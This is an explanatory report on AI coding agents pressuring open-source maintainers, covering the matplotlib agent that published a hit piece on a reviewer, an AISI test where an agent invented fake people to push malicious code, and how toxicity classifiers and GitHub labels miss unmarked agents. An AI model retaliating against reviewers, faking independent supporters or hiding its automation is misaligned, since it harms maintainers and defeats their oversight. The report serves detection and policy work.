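# How knowing that a contributor is an AI agent, and who runs it, changes the detection of pressure on open-source maintainers

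## What pressure on a maintainer is, and what the text of a message cannot show

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python plotting library matplotlib, closed a proposed code change from an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun. The agent then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. Shambaugh describes the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

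Open-source software is software whose code anyone may read, copy and propose changes to. Most proposals are made on code hosting platforms such as GitHub, and for most of those platforms' history they came from people. An AI agent is software built on a language model that takes actions over many steps, such as proposing code and posting comments, without a person approving each one. Its operator is the person or organisation that starts it, configures it and can stop it. Becoming an operator is easy. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* lists the components of an agent as a large language model, access to tools such as web search, and a set of instructions.

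AI agents now argue with the people who review their code, often in polite language that an abuse filter would not flag. Maintainers may therefore need facts about the account, as well as the text of its messages, to tell whether an agent is reasoning with them or pressuring them.

### How a pull request gets decided

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code with a discussion thread attached. Anyone with an account can usually open one. Automated tests run on the change, reviewers read it and comment, and the author revises it. Eventually a maintainer, a person with authority to accept or reject changes, merges it into the project or closes it.

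Under Matplotlib's *Pull request guidelines*, a change to the library's code needs approval from two core developers, who can alter the code directly, and a documentation change needs approval from one. A core developer can also champion a change that already has one positive review by notifying all the other core developers. If nobody asks for a second review within a week, the change can go in without a second approval. Most cases therefore depend on the attention of a few people, and occasionally on none of them asking for another review.

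Other people's approval has no formal effect, though projects may still welcome it. The *Contribution (Merge Request) Review Policy* of Exosphere, a smaller project, encourages any contributor to approve changes "even if their approval has no effect on mergeability". Such an approval is a sign that somebody has looked at the change and wants it, but it is useful to the maintainer only if that person exists.

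The people whose approval does count are few. Rahman, Imran and Damevski (2026), in *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale*, collected 124,757 conversations from 340 GitHub projects between January 2024 and January 2025. Among the 88,674 participants who held exactly one role, 76,466 had no affiliation with the project and 1,658 held a role that the researchers treat as carrying write access, which is under 2%. Matplotlib asks contributors to be patient because its reviewers have "limited bandwidth", and invites them to post a reminder if they hear nothing for a couple of days. (So a reminder, by itself, is something the project has asked for.)

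Paying people does not remove the shortage. *Bug-monitoring expectations and Fedora GNOME packages* (Brockmeier, 2026) describes how members of a Red Hat team maintain many of the packages for the GNOME desktop in Fedora, a Linux distribution, yet for years users who reported bugs in those packages got an automatic reply that nobody was actively monitoring the reports. Coding agents add to the load, because an agent can write a long reply in seconds that a maintainer needs much longer to read. Shambaugh writes that a surge of low-quality contributions was already straining matplotlib's reviewers before the dispute.

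### Pressure, argument and toxicity

Pressure is conduct that pushes a maintainer towards a decision by attaching bad consequences to refusal or making agreement seem expected, rather than by showing that the change is good. Refusing might damage the maintainer's reputation or just take up their evening. Agreement can seem expected when several apparent users ask why the change is still pending.

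Suppose a contributor offers a change that makes a function faster, and the reviewer replies that the gain is too small to justify the extra complexity. If the contributor comes back with a measurement on larger data, that is argument. If they return a month later with a report from a user whose program is too slow without the change, that is persistence with new evidence, and it would be legitimate even as the fifth message in the thread. But suppose the fifth message only rewords a claim the reviewer has already answered and asks what is still blocking the merge. That message doesn't strengthen the case for the code, but it increases the time the reviewer must spend to keep saying no.

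One rough check for pressure is whether the message would still push a maintainer to accept a change they were already certain was bad. A public accusation or a series of impatient supporters would, but a benchmark mostly wouldn't, except by removing that certainty.

Because pressure is defined here by conduct, even a contributor who sincerely believes in a change can exert it, so nobody has to settle what an agent "intends" before applying the word. Pressure in this sense also isn't always misconduct. A security researcher who sets a date for publishing a flaw deliberately makes delay riskier for the maintainer, and many projects accept the practice.

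Toxicity is different from pressure. Rahman and colleagues count a conversation as toxic if somebody in it is rude, scornful, hostile or dismissive in a way that might make an ordinary contributor feel unwanted. Under their definition, harsh criticism of code can be non-toxic if it stays professional. The definition concerns wording and its likely effect on a reader. It doesn't require anybody to be pushing for a decision, and many toxic comments don't do so.

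Some toxic comments come from maintainers. Rahman and colleagues studied 16 people who had each taken part in at least ten toxic threads. Fifteen had write access to at least one project, and all 16 had written toxic comments. Rahman and colleagues also give examples of moderation with a hostile or sarcastic tone, including a maintainer's comment, "Closing this PR as I don't enjoy being a guinea pig". So when a patient agent wears down a tired reviewer, the reviewer's comments are the most likely to trigger a toxicity filter.

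### What a content classifier scores

A content classifier is a program that scores the text of a message, for example for insults or threats, without using information about who sent it. Two designs are common. In one, developers train a fairly small language model on comments that people have labelled as toxic or not. The model gives each new comment a score, and the platform acts on scores above some threshold. In the other, a general-purpose language model receives the conversation and a written definition of toxicity, and returns a label.

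Rahman and colleagues built a system of the latter kind. A small model (Ministral, with 14 billion parameters) labels each conversation as toxic or non-toxic and scores it from 0 to 10 on eight measures, including hostility towards a person, dismissiveness, escalation, subtle criticism and language of resolution. A separate program, called the validator, uses these scores to pick out conversations where the label is probably wrong, and people then reread them.

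They had reason to keep people involved, because a much larger model, the 120-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Super, missed 101 of the 202 toxic conversations they gave it. It correctly classified all 696 non-toxic ones in the same set, which human annotators had already labelled.

Their own system also erred mostly by missing toxicity. On the full collection, the small model labelled 805 conversations toxic. The validator sent 1,874 conversations to human reviewers, who changed 169 labels, 155 of them from non-toxic to toxic. The conversations the model missed came disproportionately from longer discussions, which is a problem because a persistent contributor produces long discussions. Scores for escalation and subtle criticism best predicted a wrong label. Hostility towards a person predicted little, probably because the model handles plain insults well but has more trouble with tension that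 builds without them. Even at the best setting, the model's stated confidence identified only about one in seven of its mistakes on the 898 labelled conversations.

Toxicity detection seems to work fairly well with an inexpensive model and some targeted rereading. Rahman and colleagues estimate that 99.90% of their labels are right after human correction. That figure somewhat overstates the system's performance, because only 946 of the 124,757 conversations were toxic, and a program that labelled every conversation non-toxic would have scored 99.2%. A better guide is their check of 4,800 conversations that the model had labelled non-toxic and the validator had not flagged, of which four turned out to be toxic. At that rate, roughly a hundred toxic conversations would remain undetected in the whole collection, though four is a small number to extrapolate from.

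Making a classifier flag messages more readily can cause more false alarms. The researchers also tested ToxiShield, a trained detector built for software discussions, on their checked sample. It scored 0.148 for toxic conversations on F1, a measure that combines missed cases with false alarms and reaches 1 for perfect detection. ToxiShield tended to flag isolated frustration or negative wording without regard to the surrounding discussion, so it would tend to flag frustrated maintainers.

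Rahman and colleagues measured toxicity in conversations that ended a year before the matplotlib dispute, so none of these figures measures how often polite pressure is missed. Polite pressure presents a more basic difficulty, because a toxicity classifier is correct not to flag it.

The fifth rebuttal might read, "Thank you for taking another look. I believe I have addressed each of your points above, and I would be grateful to know what still stands in the way." It would score near zero for hostility and probably low for dismissiveness, since it engages with the reviewer. The thanks might raise its score for resolution language, which the researchers use as a sign that a heated exchange was normal debate. The message would be labeled non-toxic, which is correct under the definition. The pressure comes from the four earlier replies, the answers the reviewer has already given, and how little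 effort the sender would need to produce a sixth rebuttal.

Something like this seems to have happened at Fedora in May 2026. A quality-assurance developer complained of machine-written justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer", while a developer on the affected team remembered the same contributor's replies as slightly odd but plausible, with no arguing. Their accounts differ on whether there was an argument, but a filter for insults would have found nothing to flag either way.

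A friendly endorsement is even harder to judge. "I ran into this too, thanks for fixing it" is useful evidence if it comes from a user who ran into the bug, but it is pressure if it comes from a sockpuppet, an account that someone already taking part uses to pose as an independent person. A maintainer cannot tell the two cases apart from the text alone.

Hostile words can also be outside the message, in a page it links to. In the matplotlib dispute, the agent answered the closure of its pull request with a link to the blog post it had written about Shambaugh (Willison, 2026). A classifier that scored the post might well have flagged it. But Rahman and colleagues list as a limitation that their system considers only text and ignores external links, so a system like theirs would have scored only the comment.

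A capable language model could be given the whole thread and asked about pressure, rather than about what these classifiers detect. This would probably help with the fifth rebuttal, because the model could see that it repeats earlier points without new evidence. It would not help much with the endorsement, because what two accounts wrote doesn't establish whether they are independent. The model might notice that their styles match, but real users also write alike, and an agent can vary its style on request.

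### Who is acting, and who answers for it

Text is also a poor guide to whether an agent is involved at all. An AI-assisted contribution is work written partly or wholly with an AI tool that a person submits and answers for. Fedora's policy holds the human contributor fully accountable for such work and requires transparency about the tools, It's FOSS reported. According to Shambaugh, Matplotlib requires a human in the loop for any new code, and that person must be able to show that they understand the change. He says the problem used to be limited to people pasting in AI output, and that agents acting entirely on their own appeared only in the weeks before the dispute.

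A chatbot's reply reads the same whether a person pasted it into the thread or an agent posted it unattended. The maintainer can reason with a person who read the reply and chose to send it. But if nobody did, asking the contributor to stop may achieve nothing, and the maintainer needs to find the operator.

When an account seems to be pressing for a decision, it matters whether the maintainer knows that the actor is an agent and whether they know who operates it. Disclosure is a statement or label that an actor is an agent or that AI produced a contribution. It answers the first question but may leave the operator unnamed. Account provenance is what is known about who created an account, who controls it now, its age and its record. It can help with both questions, but it can also mislead, because a long and respectable record shows who used the account in the past, not who is using it today.

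The answers differ in practice. The table sorts four cases by what a maintainer could see during review, before anyone investigated.

| | An operator is apparent | No operator is apparent |
|---|---|---|
| The actor is visibly automated | A labelled bot that proposes updates to the libraries a project depends on | The matplotlib agent, MJ Rathbun |
| The actor looks like a person | The agent behind an established Fedora account | The agent with invented identities in a UK government test |

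The bot in the first cell is Dependabot, which GitHub runs. Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / matplotlib/matplotlib issues and pull requests* includes an update to matplotlib opened under the name "dependabot[bot]". Dependabot is simpler than an AI agent, and it is included as the case where a maintainer has nothing to work out.

It was also no secret that MJ Rathbun was an AI agent. Mossdorf reports in *WTF* that Shambaugh's explanation for closing the pull request began "According to your website". The operator stayed anonymous even when coming forward in mid-February, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

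In the Fedora case, both questions seemed settled because the account belonged to a named person with a history in the project, but he said that someone else had taken over his credentials. The last case is from *Incident Report* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. During a test with open internet access and some safety filters switched off, an agent created several fake people to press a real maintainer into approving malicious code. The maintainer refused.

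## How code hosting platforms label automated accounts and assign responsibility for them

On GitHub, what a maintainer can see about an agent depends mostly on how the agent signs in. It can act as an app, through an account set up for automation, through somebody's personal account, or as a vendor's agent working for a named user. The same model could therefore post the same comment as a marked bot or as what looks like an ordinary contributor.

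GitHub's own survey found that agents started over 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは*, which covers the same survey, puts the September total at 110 million. GitHub excluded the bots it could identify and then looked for signs of AI involvement in what remained, so it presumably counted an agent that left no such sign as a person.

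### Apps with a bot mark

A GitHub App is software that a developer registers with GitHub, with its own name and permissions. According to GitHub's documentation, an app can act on behalf of a user or independently of any user. When it acts independently, GitHub adds "[bot]" to its name and shows a bot label beside its comments, as with the dependabot[bot] updates to matplotlib. The app's developer cannot switch off these marks.

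When an app posts a comment on a user's behalf, GitHub attributes the comment to the user and adds a small badge for the app to the user's picture. A reader skimming a long thread could easily miss the badge.

A maintainer can learn from a bot mark which app acted, but often not who was running it. The app's developer may be a company with thousands of customers, and the customer who installed the app decides what it works on. Jobs on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for running automated tasks, usually post as github-actions[bot], a name shared across all projects that use the service. The maintainer can still find the operator of such a job, because it runs in the project's own repository (the store that holds its code) and a colleague must have configured it.

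Normally, a repository administrator has to install an app before it can write there. GitHub's most reliable label for automated accounts therefore mostly covers agents that a project has invited, and an uninvited agent arguing for its own pull request will rarely carry it.

Even invited agents with identical marks could have very different powers, so a maintainer can learn little from the mark about what an agent can do. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) covers a feature that runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions. By default, the agent can only read the repository, and a separate job with its own narrow permissions makes any changes. Those protections don't apply if the person who sets up the workflow gives the agent direct write access or adds custom jobs.

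### Machine accounts

According to GitHub's documentation, user accounts are intended for humans, but people can create one to automate activity. The documentation calls this a "machine user", and the terms of service call it a "machine account". It has a username, profile page and comment history like any other user account, and it doesn't carry the "bot" label that GitHub puts on apps. Unless the owner puts "bot" in the username or explains the account in its profile, it looks to a maintainer like a person's account.

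MJ Rathbun posted on GitHub under the account name crabby rathbun. Its website disclosed that it was an AI agent but not who ran it. Either the operator or the agent wrote that disclosure, and either could have left it out. SoylentNews' *AI bot seemingly shames developer for rejected pull request* reproduces a passage in which Shambaugh could identify his critic only as "an AI agent of unknown ownership".

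Another agent active that month, "Kai Gritun", opened more than a hundred pull requests to 95 projects. Kikar HaShabbat's *אין לנו כלים להתמודד*, an Israeli news report, traces the first suspicion to an email the agent sent to Nolan Lawson, who maintains the database project PouchDB. The agent offered him paid consulting and described itself as an autonomous agent that could write and ship code. This disclosure to one maintainer did not help reviewers on the other projects, who had only the account to judge from.

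### A person's own account

An agent can also work through somebody's existing account. The account holder gives it an access token, a string of characters that stands in for a password, and the agent posts under the holder's name. GitHub attributes any action taken through a user account to that account, including opening an issue or reviewing a pull request. The page doesn't show whether the holder or the agent wrote a comment.

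This route gives the maintainer a name, usually the operator's, because most people who lend an agent their credentials also run it. It fails when someone else has the credentials, which the Fedora contributor said had happened to him. Shared access can cause a milder version of the same problem, although GitHub's terms allow only one person to use a login.

Each commit, or saved set of changes, also has author and committer fields, but the names in them are weak evidence of who made it. GitHub's *Push attribution for commits in limited public preview* (2026) explains that both fields are text supplied by the software that uploads the commit. Anyone with write access to a repository can enter any name and email address. An intruder who has taken over a minor account could therefore upload code that appears to come from a trusted maintainer.

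GitHub's remedy, a preview feature announced on 12 October 2026, records which authenticated account pushed (uploaded) each commit and shows that account next to the author and committer. A project can also turn on a rule that blocks a push if the committer's details don't match a verified email address of the pushing account. This would catch a forged name, but it would not reveal an agent using a valid token, because the token authenticates the account and not whoever or whatever is using it. The preview is open only to GitHub Enterprise customers, which leaves out most volunteer projects.

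A separate GitHub feature comes closer to checking for a person. Organisations on the Enterprise Cloud plan can now require "proof of presence", which makes members sign in again or pass a multi-factor challenge before taking a high-impact action. An unattended agent with only a token would probably fail this check. But the check covers only high-impact actions by an organisation's own members, so it wouldn't stop an outside account from repeatedly posting polite rebuttals.

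### Vendor agents that act for a named user

GitHub attributes the work of its own coding agent more fully. A user gives Copilot cloud agent a task, and the agent works on GitHub's servers and opens a pull request with the result. Until 2026, GitHub showed only Copilot's name on that pull request in several of the places where people look.

GitHub's *Generated release notes credit you for Copilot pull requests* describes a change to automatically generated release notes, which list the changes in a new version of a project. An entry that used to end "by @copilot" now ends with the username of the developer who asked for the work, followed by "with @copilot". This applies to all repositories and plans. However, release notes list only changes that a maintainer has merged, so the credit appears after any argument over the pull request has ended.

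The change to search is more useful during review. A search for a user's pull requests now also returns those Copilot opened at that user's direction, according to GitHub's *Copilot-authored pull requests now included in author searches*. Finding both previously took several searches. GitHub describes the combined result as "all of the pull requests a user is responsible for". Its new pull request dashboard shows the author of Copilot's pull requests as the username "with Copilot". GitHub changed search on its website and mobile app first, and scheduled the same change to its APIs for 16 July.

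This makes it easier for a maintainer to ask the right person to stop, but somewhat harder to see how much of a contributor's record is their own work, since the default search now mixes it with their agent's. The trade-off seems good if the immediate problem is an agent that keeps contesting a decision.

GitHub still treats Copilot as a bot for other purposes. GitHub's *Copilot code review* (2026) gives Copilot cloud agent as an example of a bot that authors pull requests. When such a pull request triggers an automatic review by Copilot, there is no licensed user to charge, so GitHub can bill the organisation. A single pull request can therefore have a bot as its author, appear in a search under a developer's name, and generate a review that the developer's employer pays for. Only the developer's name is much help to someone who wants the agent to stop.

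GitHub also hosts agents from other vendors, which it began to bring together under Agent HQ in October 2025 (GitHub, *Introducing Agent HQ*). If somebody assigns an issue (a thread for a bug report or a task) to Copilot, Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's Codex, GitHub shows the agent's session under the assignee. Readers can see whether the agent is queued, working, waiting for review or finished, and can open the session logs. But GitHub mentions only Copilot when describing its changes to search and release notes. A project's own members normally decide who gets an issue, so these sessions mainly show agents working for the project.

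The user of a vendor's agent can avoid all this attribution by copying the agent's code and opening the pull request themselves. Many projects would prefer that, because a person is then submitting AI-assisted work.

### Reasons and confidence for automated issue actions

Projects also use their own agents to sort and close issues. In a 2026 public preview, GitHub began showing a rationale and a confidence level for each supported action these agents take. For example, an agent proposing to close an issue as a duplicate records a reason and rates its confidence as high, medium or low. By default, GitHub applies high-confidence actions at once and holds the others until somebody accepts or declines them. Administrators can change that threshold.

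An outside contributor whose issue disappears can dispute the recorded reason, and a maintainer can trace what the agent changed. But the agent writes both the reason and the confidence rating, so if it is confident but wrong, its change will be applied without review. GitHub describes the approval step as "a workflow convenience, not a security control", because an agent with permission to change issues can skip the suggestion and make the change directly.

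At launch, the feature covered labels, types, other fields, assignees and closing, but not comments or arguments over a pull request. A maintainer facing a persistent outside agent gets neither a rationale nor a confidence rating from it, and might not gain much from them.

### What GitHub's terms require

The terms of service assign responsibility whether or not an account has a mark. Under the version effective 27 April 2026, GitHub requires that a human create every account, and it does not permit bots to register accounts. It does allow a machine account, on these conditions:

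- An individual human sets it up, accepts the terms on its behalf and provides a valid email address.
- The account performs only automated tasks.
- Its owner has no more than one free machine account in addition to one free personal account.

Several people may direct a machine account on GitHub, but its owner is "ultimately responsible for the machine's actions". Suppose an engineer registers a machine account and three colleagues give it tasks. If one colleague has it lobby for a pull request, the engineer answers to GitHub, even though the colleague is the one who could explain why.

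The human requirement applies to registration. A person who opens an account and permanently hands it to an agent has complied, provided the account meets the other conditions, but an agent that registers itself has broken the terms however it behaves afterwards. On GitHub, an agent that registered accounts for several invented people, like the one in AISI's test, would break the terms with the first account. A human operator who opened the same accounts by hand would exceed the limit on free accounts.

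An operator who lets an agent use their personal account instead of a machine account is still responsible for what it does, because GitHub's terms hold account holders responsible for all activity under their accounts. GitHub also defines a "user" to include whoever directs an account's use, which fits an operator fairly well. If an agent works through an organisation, GitHub considers the organisation's owner responsible. Account holders must also keep their credentials secure and report unauthorised use promptly. Read literally, the terms would make the holder of a hijacked account responsible for what the intruder posted, which seems harsh but gives people a reason to report a takeover quickly.

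Under the account requirements, the owner of a machine account does not have to label it as automated or publish their own name. Only a project's rules or the law could require either.

These terms were probably still in force in autumn 2026. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to policy documents, logged a revision on 16 July that only removed navigation text from the top of the page. GitHub promises 30 days' notice of material changes. El Español's *GitHub refuerza Copilot combinando modelos de IA y reforzando su infraestructura* (2026) reports no new kind of account for agents among the announcements at GitHub's annual conference on 28 October, which covered topics such as choosing between models, coordinating agents and scanning code for vulnerabilities. The same article describes human programmers and coding agents on the platform as indistinguishable.

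### The operator GitHub can reach and the one a maintainer can see

All of this responsibility is between the account holder and GitHub. A free personal account requires a valid email address, and other details, including a real name, are optional. GitHub asks for more from paying customers, for billing, and from anyone who signs up for a company. So for a free machine account, GitHub may hold little more than an address from a free email provider. GitHub can send a warning to that address, remove the content or close the account, but it may not be able to establish who the owner is.

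The maintainer sees only a username and whatever the owner chose to put in the profile. If they ask in the thread who is running the account, the agent itself may reply. They can close the pull request, block the account or report it to GitHub, which has separate rules on abusive conduct, but none of these steps gives them the operator's name. The Rathbun operator did make a statement, but it was anonymous, so matplotlib's maintainers still could not identify who the operator was.

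There is a good argument for leaving real names optional. Many people contribute to open-source software under pseudonyms, some of them to avoid harassment, and a rule that exposed every operator's legal identity would be hard to confine to agents. A maintainer who wants an agent to stop only needs a way to contact someone who can instruct it, through an account that person reads. GitHub already provides this for Copilot by showing the requesting user, who may be pseudonymous. It could do the same for machine accounts by publicly linking each one to its owner's personal account. This would reduce privacy fairly little, but maintainers still couldn't reach an owner who gave GitHub a throwaway identity.

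In late October 2026, GitHub opened a preview that improves operators' records of their agents (GitHub, 2026). In the preview, agents built with Copilot's development kit can send requests to Copilot under an app's identity, without a signed-in user's credentials. GitHub attributes and bills the usage to the organisation that installed the app. The organisation's owners can see which apps have access, find each app's usage in their reports and suspend an app to cut off its access. A company could use this to trace a misbehaving agent much faster. But the records cover the agent's use of Copilot and go to that company's owners, so a maintainer elsewhere would still have to work out which company to ask.

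### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab's service accounts are machine users that belong to a group or a whole installation, not to an individual, and nobody can sign in to the website with one. In 2025 GitLab added composite identity to some of its AI features. With composite identity, an agent's request carries the identities of both the service account and the person who asked for the work, and GitLab allows the action only if both have permission. An agent therefore cannot open a private project for someone who has no access to it.

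GitHub's terms give each machine account one responsible owner, however many people direct it. GitLab's composite identity ties each request to the person who made it, which is closer to what an investigator would want to know. But it is a permissions check, and it covers only agents that work through that system. If someone gives their own agent a personal access token, it will look like an ordinary user on GitLab too.

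### What a mark proves, and what a missing mark leaves open

Labels and account records are better evidence of how an action reached the platform than of who wrote the words, since a person can write a message and have an app post it. The press report on SoylentNews raises this possibility for the Rathbun blog post, which the agent's operator could have written or prompted and then presented as the agent's own work.

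| What the maintainer sees | What it proves | What its absence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub's bot mark | The action came through that app | An agent may be using an ordinary user account |
| "Bot" or "AI agent" in a username, profile or linked website | Somebody, or the agent itself, chose that description | The owner of a machine account may have added no description |
| A username "with Copilot" | That account directed Copilot to open the pull request | The user may have run a different agent, or pasted in its output |
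| An authenticated pusher on a commit | That account's credentials uploaded the code | The project may not have access to the preview |

A label is also poor evidence about the quality of a change. According to @IT, in September 2026 users merged 90% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks, compared with about 86% of those with no detected AI involvement. These figures make it hard to treat automation as a defect in itself, but they don't show that agents write better code for other people's projects, because many users were probably merging work from their own agents.

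The more agents go unmarked, the less a maintainer can conclude from a missing mark. Suppose a project receives 100 pull requests and agents started 40 of them, roughly GitHub's overall share for September. If 10 of those 40 carry a bot mark or a Copilot attribution, agents started 30 of the 90 pull requests without one. The chance that an agent started a given pull request is then 33% if it has no mark, compared with 40% overall. The 10 is invented, and a volunteer project's mix may be very different from GitHub's as a whole. But for an unmarked pull request to have a 95% chance of coming from a person, at least 37 of the 40 started by agents would have to carry a mark, and an operator who expects a project to turn agents away has a reason to leave it off.

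## How project rules on AI contributions change what a rejection means

A maintainer can close a pull request because the code is bad or because the project does not accept that kind of contribution. A contributor can answer a complaint about the code with a test or a measurement, but these don't answer a rule against AI-generated work, because their results don't depend on who wrote the code. When a project has such a rule, a maintainer needs to ask whether the contribution is allowed before asking whether the argument for it is fair.

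### Four kinds of rule

The strictest rule is a ban on all AI-generated work. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) quotes the programming language Zig's ban on large language model (LLM) output: "No LLM-generated content, whether it be code or prose". Some bans allow exceptions. The operating system NetBSD presumes that a language model's code is tainted, but its core group can approve such code in writing beforehand, according to *To Ban or not to Ban?* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026).

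Other projects ban autonomous agents but accept some AI-assisted work from people. Linebender, which develops graphics libraries, has the rule "we do not allow LLM bots" and also refuses pull requests generated entirely by a model. A person may submit partly AI-generated work after reviewing it as carefully as they would review a human's work. Linebender could therefore accept code from a person that it would reject from an agent.

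Under a disclosure rule, contributors may submit AI-generated work if they declare it. Coder's *AI Contribution Guidelines* include this rule for pull requests written mostly by AI: "Contributors must disclose AI involvement in the pull request description". One reason that Scientific Python, a community of scientific software projects, gives for disclosure is that a reviewer who knows which model wrote the code can use one from a different family to help check it.

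The fourth kind of rule requires a person to understand or review the work. HashiCorp's *AI Usage*, the policy for its infrastructure tool Terraform, requires contributors to understand their code "deeply enough to explain it in your own words". The data project Meltano holds AI-assisted work to the same quality standard as any other. But under its *Agentic Coding* rules, maintainers close a pull request without review if the submitter appears not to have reviewed, understood and tested it.

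HashiCorp and Coder also require pull requests to come from humans' accounts, not bot accounts. This gives maintainers someone to hold responsible, but it also steers agents away from the accounts that GitHub marks as automated. Maintainers then depend on contributors to disclose that an agent was involved.

Some projects restrict all outside contributions, so a maintainer can close a patch that breaks the rules without deciding whether an agent wrote it. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), a study of AI-associated security fixes, lists the web browser Ladybird, which accepts pull requests only from its maintainers, and the terminal program Ghostty, which asks that each pull request relate to an issue the project has already accepted.

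### How common the rules are

Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli searched the 2,000 most popular active repositories on GitHub. They looked in contribution guides, dedicated policy files and the instruction files that projects keep for coding agents, then read the matches by hand. They found AI policies in 245 repositories, or about one in eight. The true number is probably a little higher, since a project may keep its rules on its own website. They then added the policies of 36 well-known projects and organisations and classified all 281. When two of the researchers independently classified the same 30 policies, they agreed on 90% of the labels.

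| What the policy does | Policies, out of 281 |
|---|---|
| Permits or encourages AI in code contributions | 234 (83.3%) |
| Forbids AI in code contributions | 42 (14.9%) |
| Forbids AI in every kind of contribution | 15 (5.3%) |
| Requires a high level of human involvement | 189 (67.3%) |
| Requires disclosure of AI use | 137 (48.8%) |
| Makes the human contributor accountable | 122 (43.4%) |
| Forbids AI in comments and discussion | 78 (27.8%) |

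Hora and colleagues also recorded 188 measures against low-quality AI work, including 26 bans on autonomous agents. Many of these projects welcome AI-assisted code, so their objection is to unsupervised work.

Disclosure rules mostly cover the patch. Of the 105 places that policies named for disclosure, 68 were the pull request description, 28 the commit message, six the issue description and only two comments. On many projects, then, an agent could declare that it wrote the patch and then post five machine-written rebuttals without labelling them. Of 122 requirements about what to disclose, 56 were for a description of how the contributor used AI, 40 for the tool's name, 16 for the extent of its use and nine for the model version.

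The 78 bans on AI in discussion are more directly relevant to pressure. The database project DuckDB reserves the right to hide comments that its maintainers believe AI wrote. A maintainer there could hide the polite fifth rebuttal without deciding whether it was pressure, but would still have to decide whether AI wrote it.

Projects also disagree about AI tags in commit messages. Apache Kafka, a data-streaming system, asks contributors to add a tag such as "Co-Authored-By" when they have used AI. The Python library Requests requires contributors to remove any tag that credits a language model as co-author. So a missing tag may only mean that the contributor followed the project's instructions.

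*AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) had earlier found 118 policies in 1,000 popular repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required disclosure and 74% required a human in the loop. But the study used a different sample and grouped policies that merely discouraged AI with those that banned it. Those differences could account for the entire rise from 78% to 83%, so the table doesn't establish that projects are becoming more permissive.

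Yang and colleagues studied the reasoning behind the rules in 67 projects, using texts available in February 2026. They judged that 14 projects saw AI-generated work as a risk that review could not remove, 40 accepted it under rules written specifically for AI, and 13 relied on their ordinary quality standards. Twenty-three projects mixed more than one approach. The researchers looked for prominent projects that already had rules and followed links from those to others, so these counts cannot be used to estimate how common each approach is.

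### Instructions addressed to agents

A few projects write rules for the agent to read. Hora and Robbes quote a request in Terraform's contribution guide that begins "If you are an LLM agent or using an LLM agent". The project offers "expedited processing" to contributors who disclose this in the pull request's title. Maintainers see titles in the list of pull requests, so they would know about the agent before opening the discussion.

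It isn't clear whether "expedited" means a faster review or a faster closure. Terraform's AI usage policy asks for disclosure in the description rather than the title, and requires a human-owned account and a person who has reviewed every line. An unattended agent that followed the request to disclose in the title might therefore only get its contribution rejected sooner. A supervised agent working from its operator's account could comply with both the request and the policy.

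Other projects tell agents not to submit work themselves. The maintainers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, tell fully autonomous agents not to contribute and to remove the project from their list of targets. DSPy, a toolkit for building software on language models, tells agents to have their user submit the work.

A draft from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, goes further. In *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)*, the foundation proposes wording for the instruction file AGENTS.md that would forbid an agent to post anything publicly, including replies to issues. The agent would write the text and a person would send it. Contributors could still object to a rejection, but a person would have to spend time on each rebuttal, as the reviewer does. Under the draft, an agent that cannot follow a rule should also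 "stop and say which one", which would be a legitimate reply to almost any rejection.

Drupal, a system for managing websites, discourages people from using language models for comments. If someone does so anyway, the project's *AGENTS.md* file requires the published text to disclose it by ending with "Generated with the help of an LLM."

Yang and colleagues point out that these files work only if the tools read and follow them. An agent that posts despite the rules may never have loaded the file, or its operator's instructions may have taken priority. A maintainer therefore can't infer much from a breach about why the agent acted, but the breach is a simple reason to close the pull request.

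### One rejected patch under three rules

Suppose a small library crashes when it opens an empty file. An account submits a 40-line patch that fixes the crash, and all the tests pass. A maintainer closes the pull request with the comment "This looks AI-generated". The account replies that the fix works and that three users have reported the crash.

If the project bans AI-generated work, the maintainer can accept everything in that reply and still be right to refuse the patch. If the maintainer wrongly concluded that the patch was AI-generated, a legitimate reply would correct that mistake. The contributor might write, "I wrote this myself, and here are the two earlier attempts I saved." Explaining the code would help less, because the ban excludes AI-written code even if the contributor understands it. Linebender calls declarations that a pull request contains no AI-generated content "unverifiable",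 so a bare denial may not change much.

The contributor could also ask the project to change the rule, or to make an exception if it grants them, but that request belongs wherever the project makes its rules. The reviewer of a pull request often has no authority to waive a rule, and every further message in the thread takes more of their time. A second message there about how good the fix is would already be pressure, or close to it. A person can normally still report the crash in their own words, even if nobody may use the patch.

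If a project rejects a pull request because it lacks a required AI disclosure, the contributor can usually add the statement and ask once for the pull request to be reopened. They can also say that they used no AI, or that their use fell below the project's threshold. Whether it did can be hard to settle, because policies often require disclosure only for "significant" or "substantial" use. The game engine Godot is unusually precise in presuming that changes under 15 lines are trivial. After an adequate disclosure, the contributor can legitimately argue for the change on its merits again, unless the project treats late disclosure as a reason to refuse. Deno, which runs JavaScript programs, doesn't penalize the use of AI tools but rejects pull requests on suspicion of undisclosed use. Because suspicion is such a low standard of proof, contributors need a chance to correct mistakes.

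If a project has no rule on AI contributions, a maintainer who rejects a patch because an AI wrote it is applying an unpublished standard. The maintainer may still decline the patch, since a project doesn't owe anyone a merge, but the contributor can fairly ask what is wrong with the code and offer evidence that it works. Most popular projects had no such rule when Hora and colleagues searched, so an agent that defends its patch on the merits there isn't breaking one. Repeating the same points without new evidence would still be pressure.

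| Reply to the closure | Ban on AI-generated work | Disclosure required | No rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You are mistaken, I did not use AI" | Legitimate, preferably with drafts or other evidence | Legitimate | Legitimate, though AI use breaks no rule |
| "The project should change this rule" | Legitimate where the project makes rules | Legitimate where the project makes rules | A proposal for a new rule belongs in the same place |
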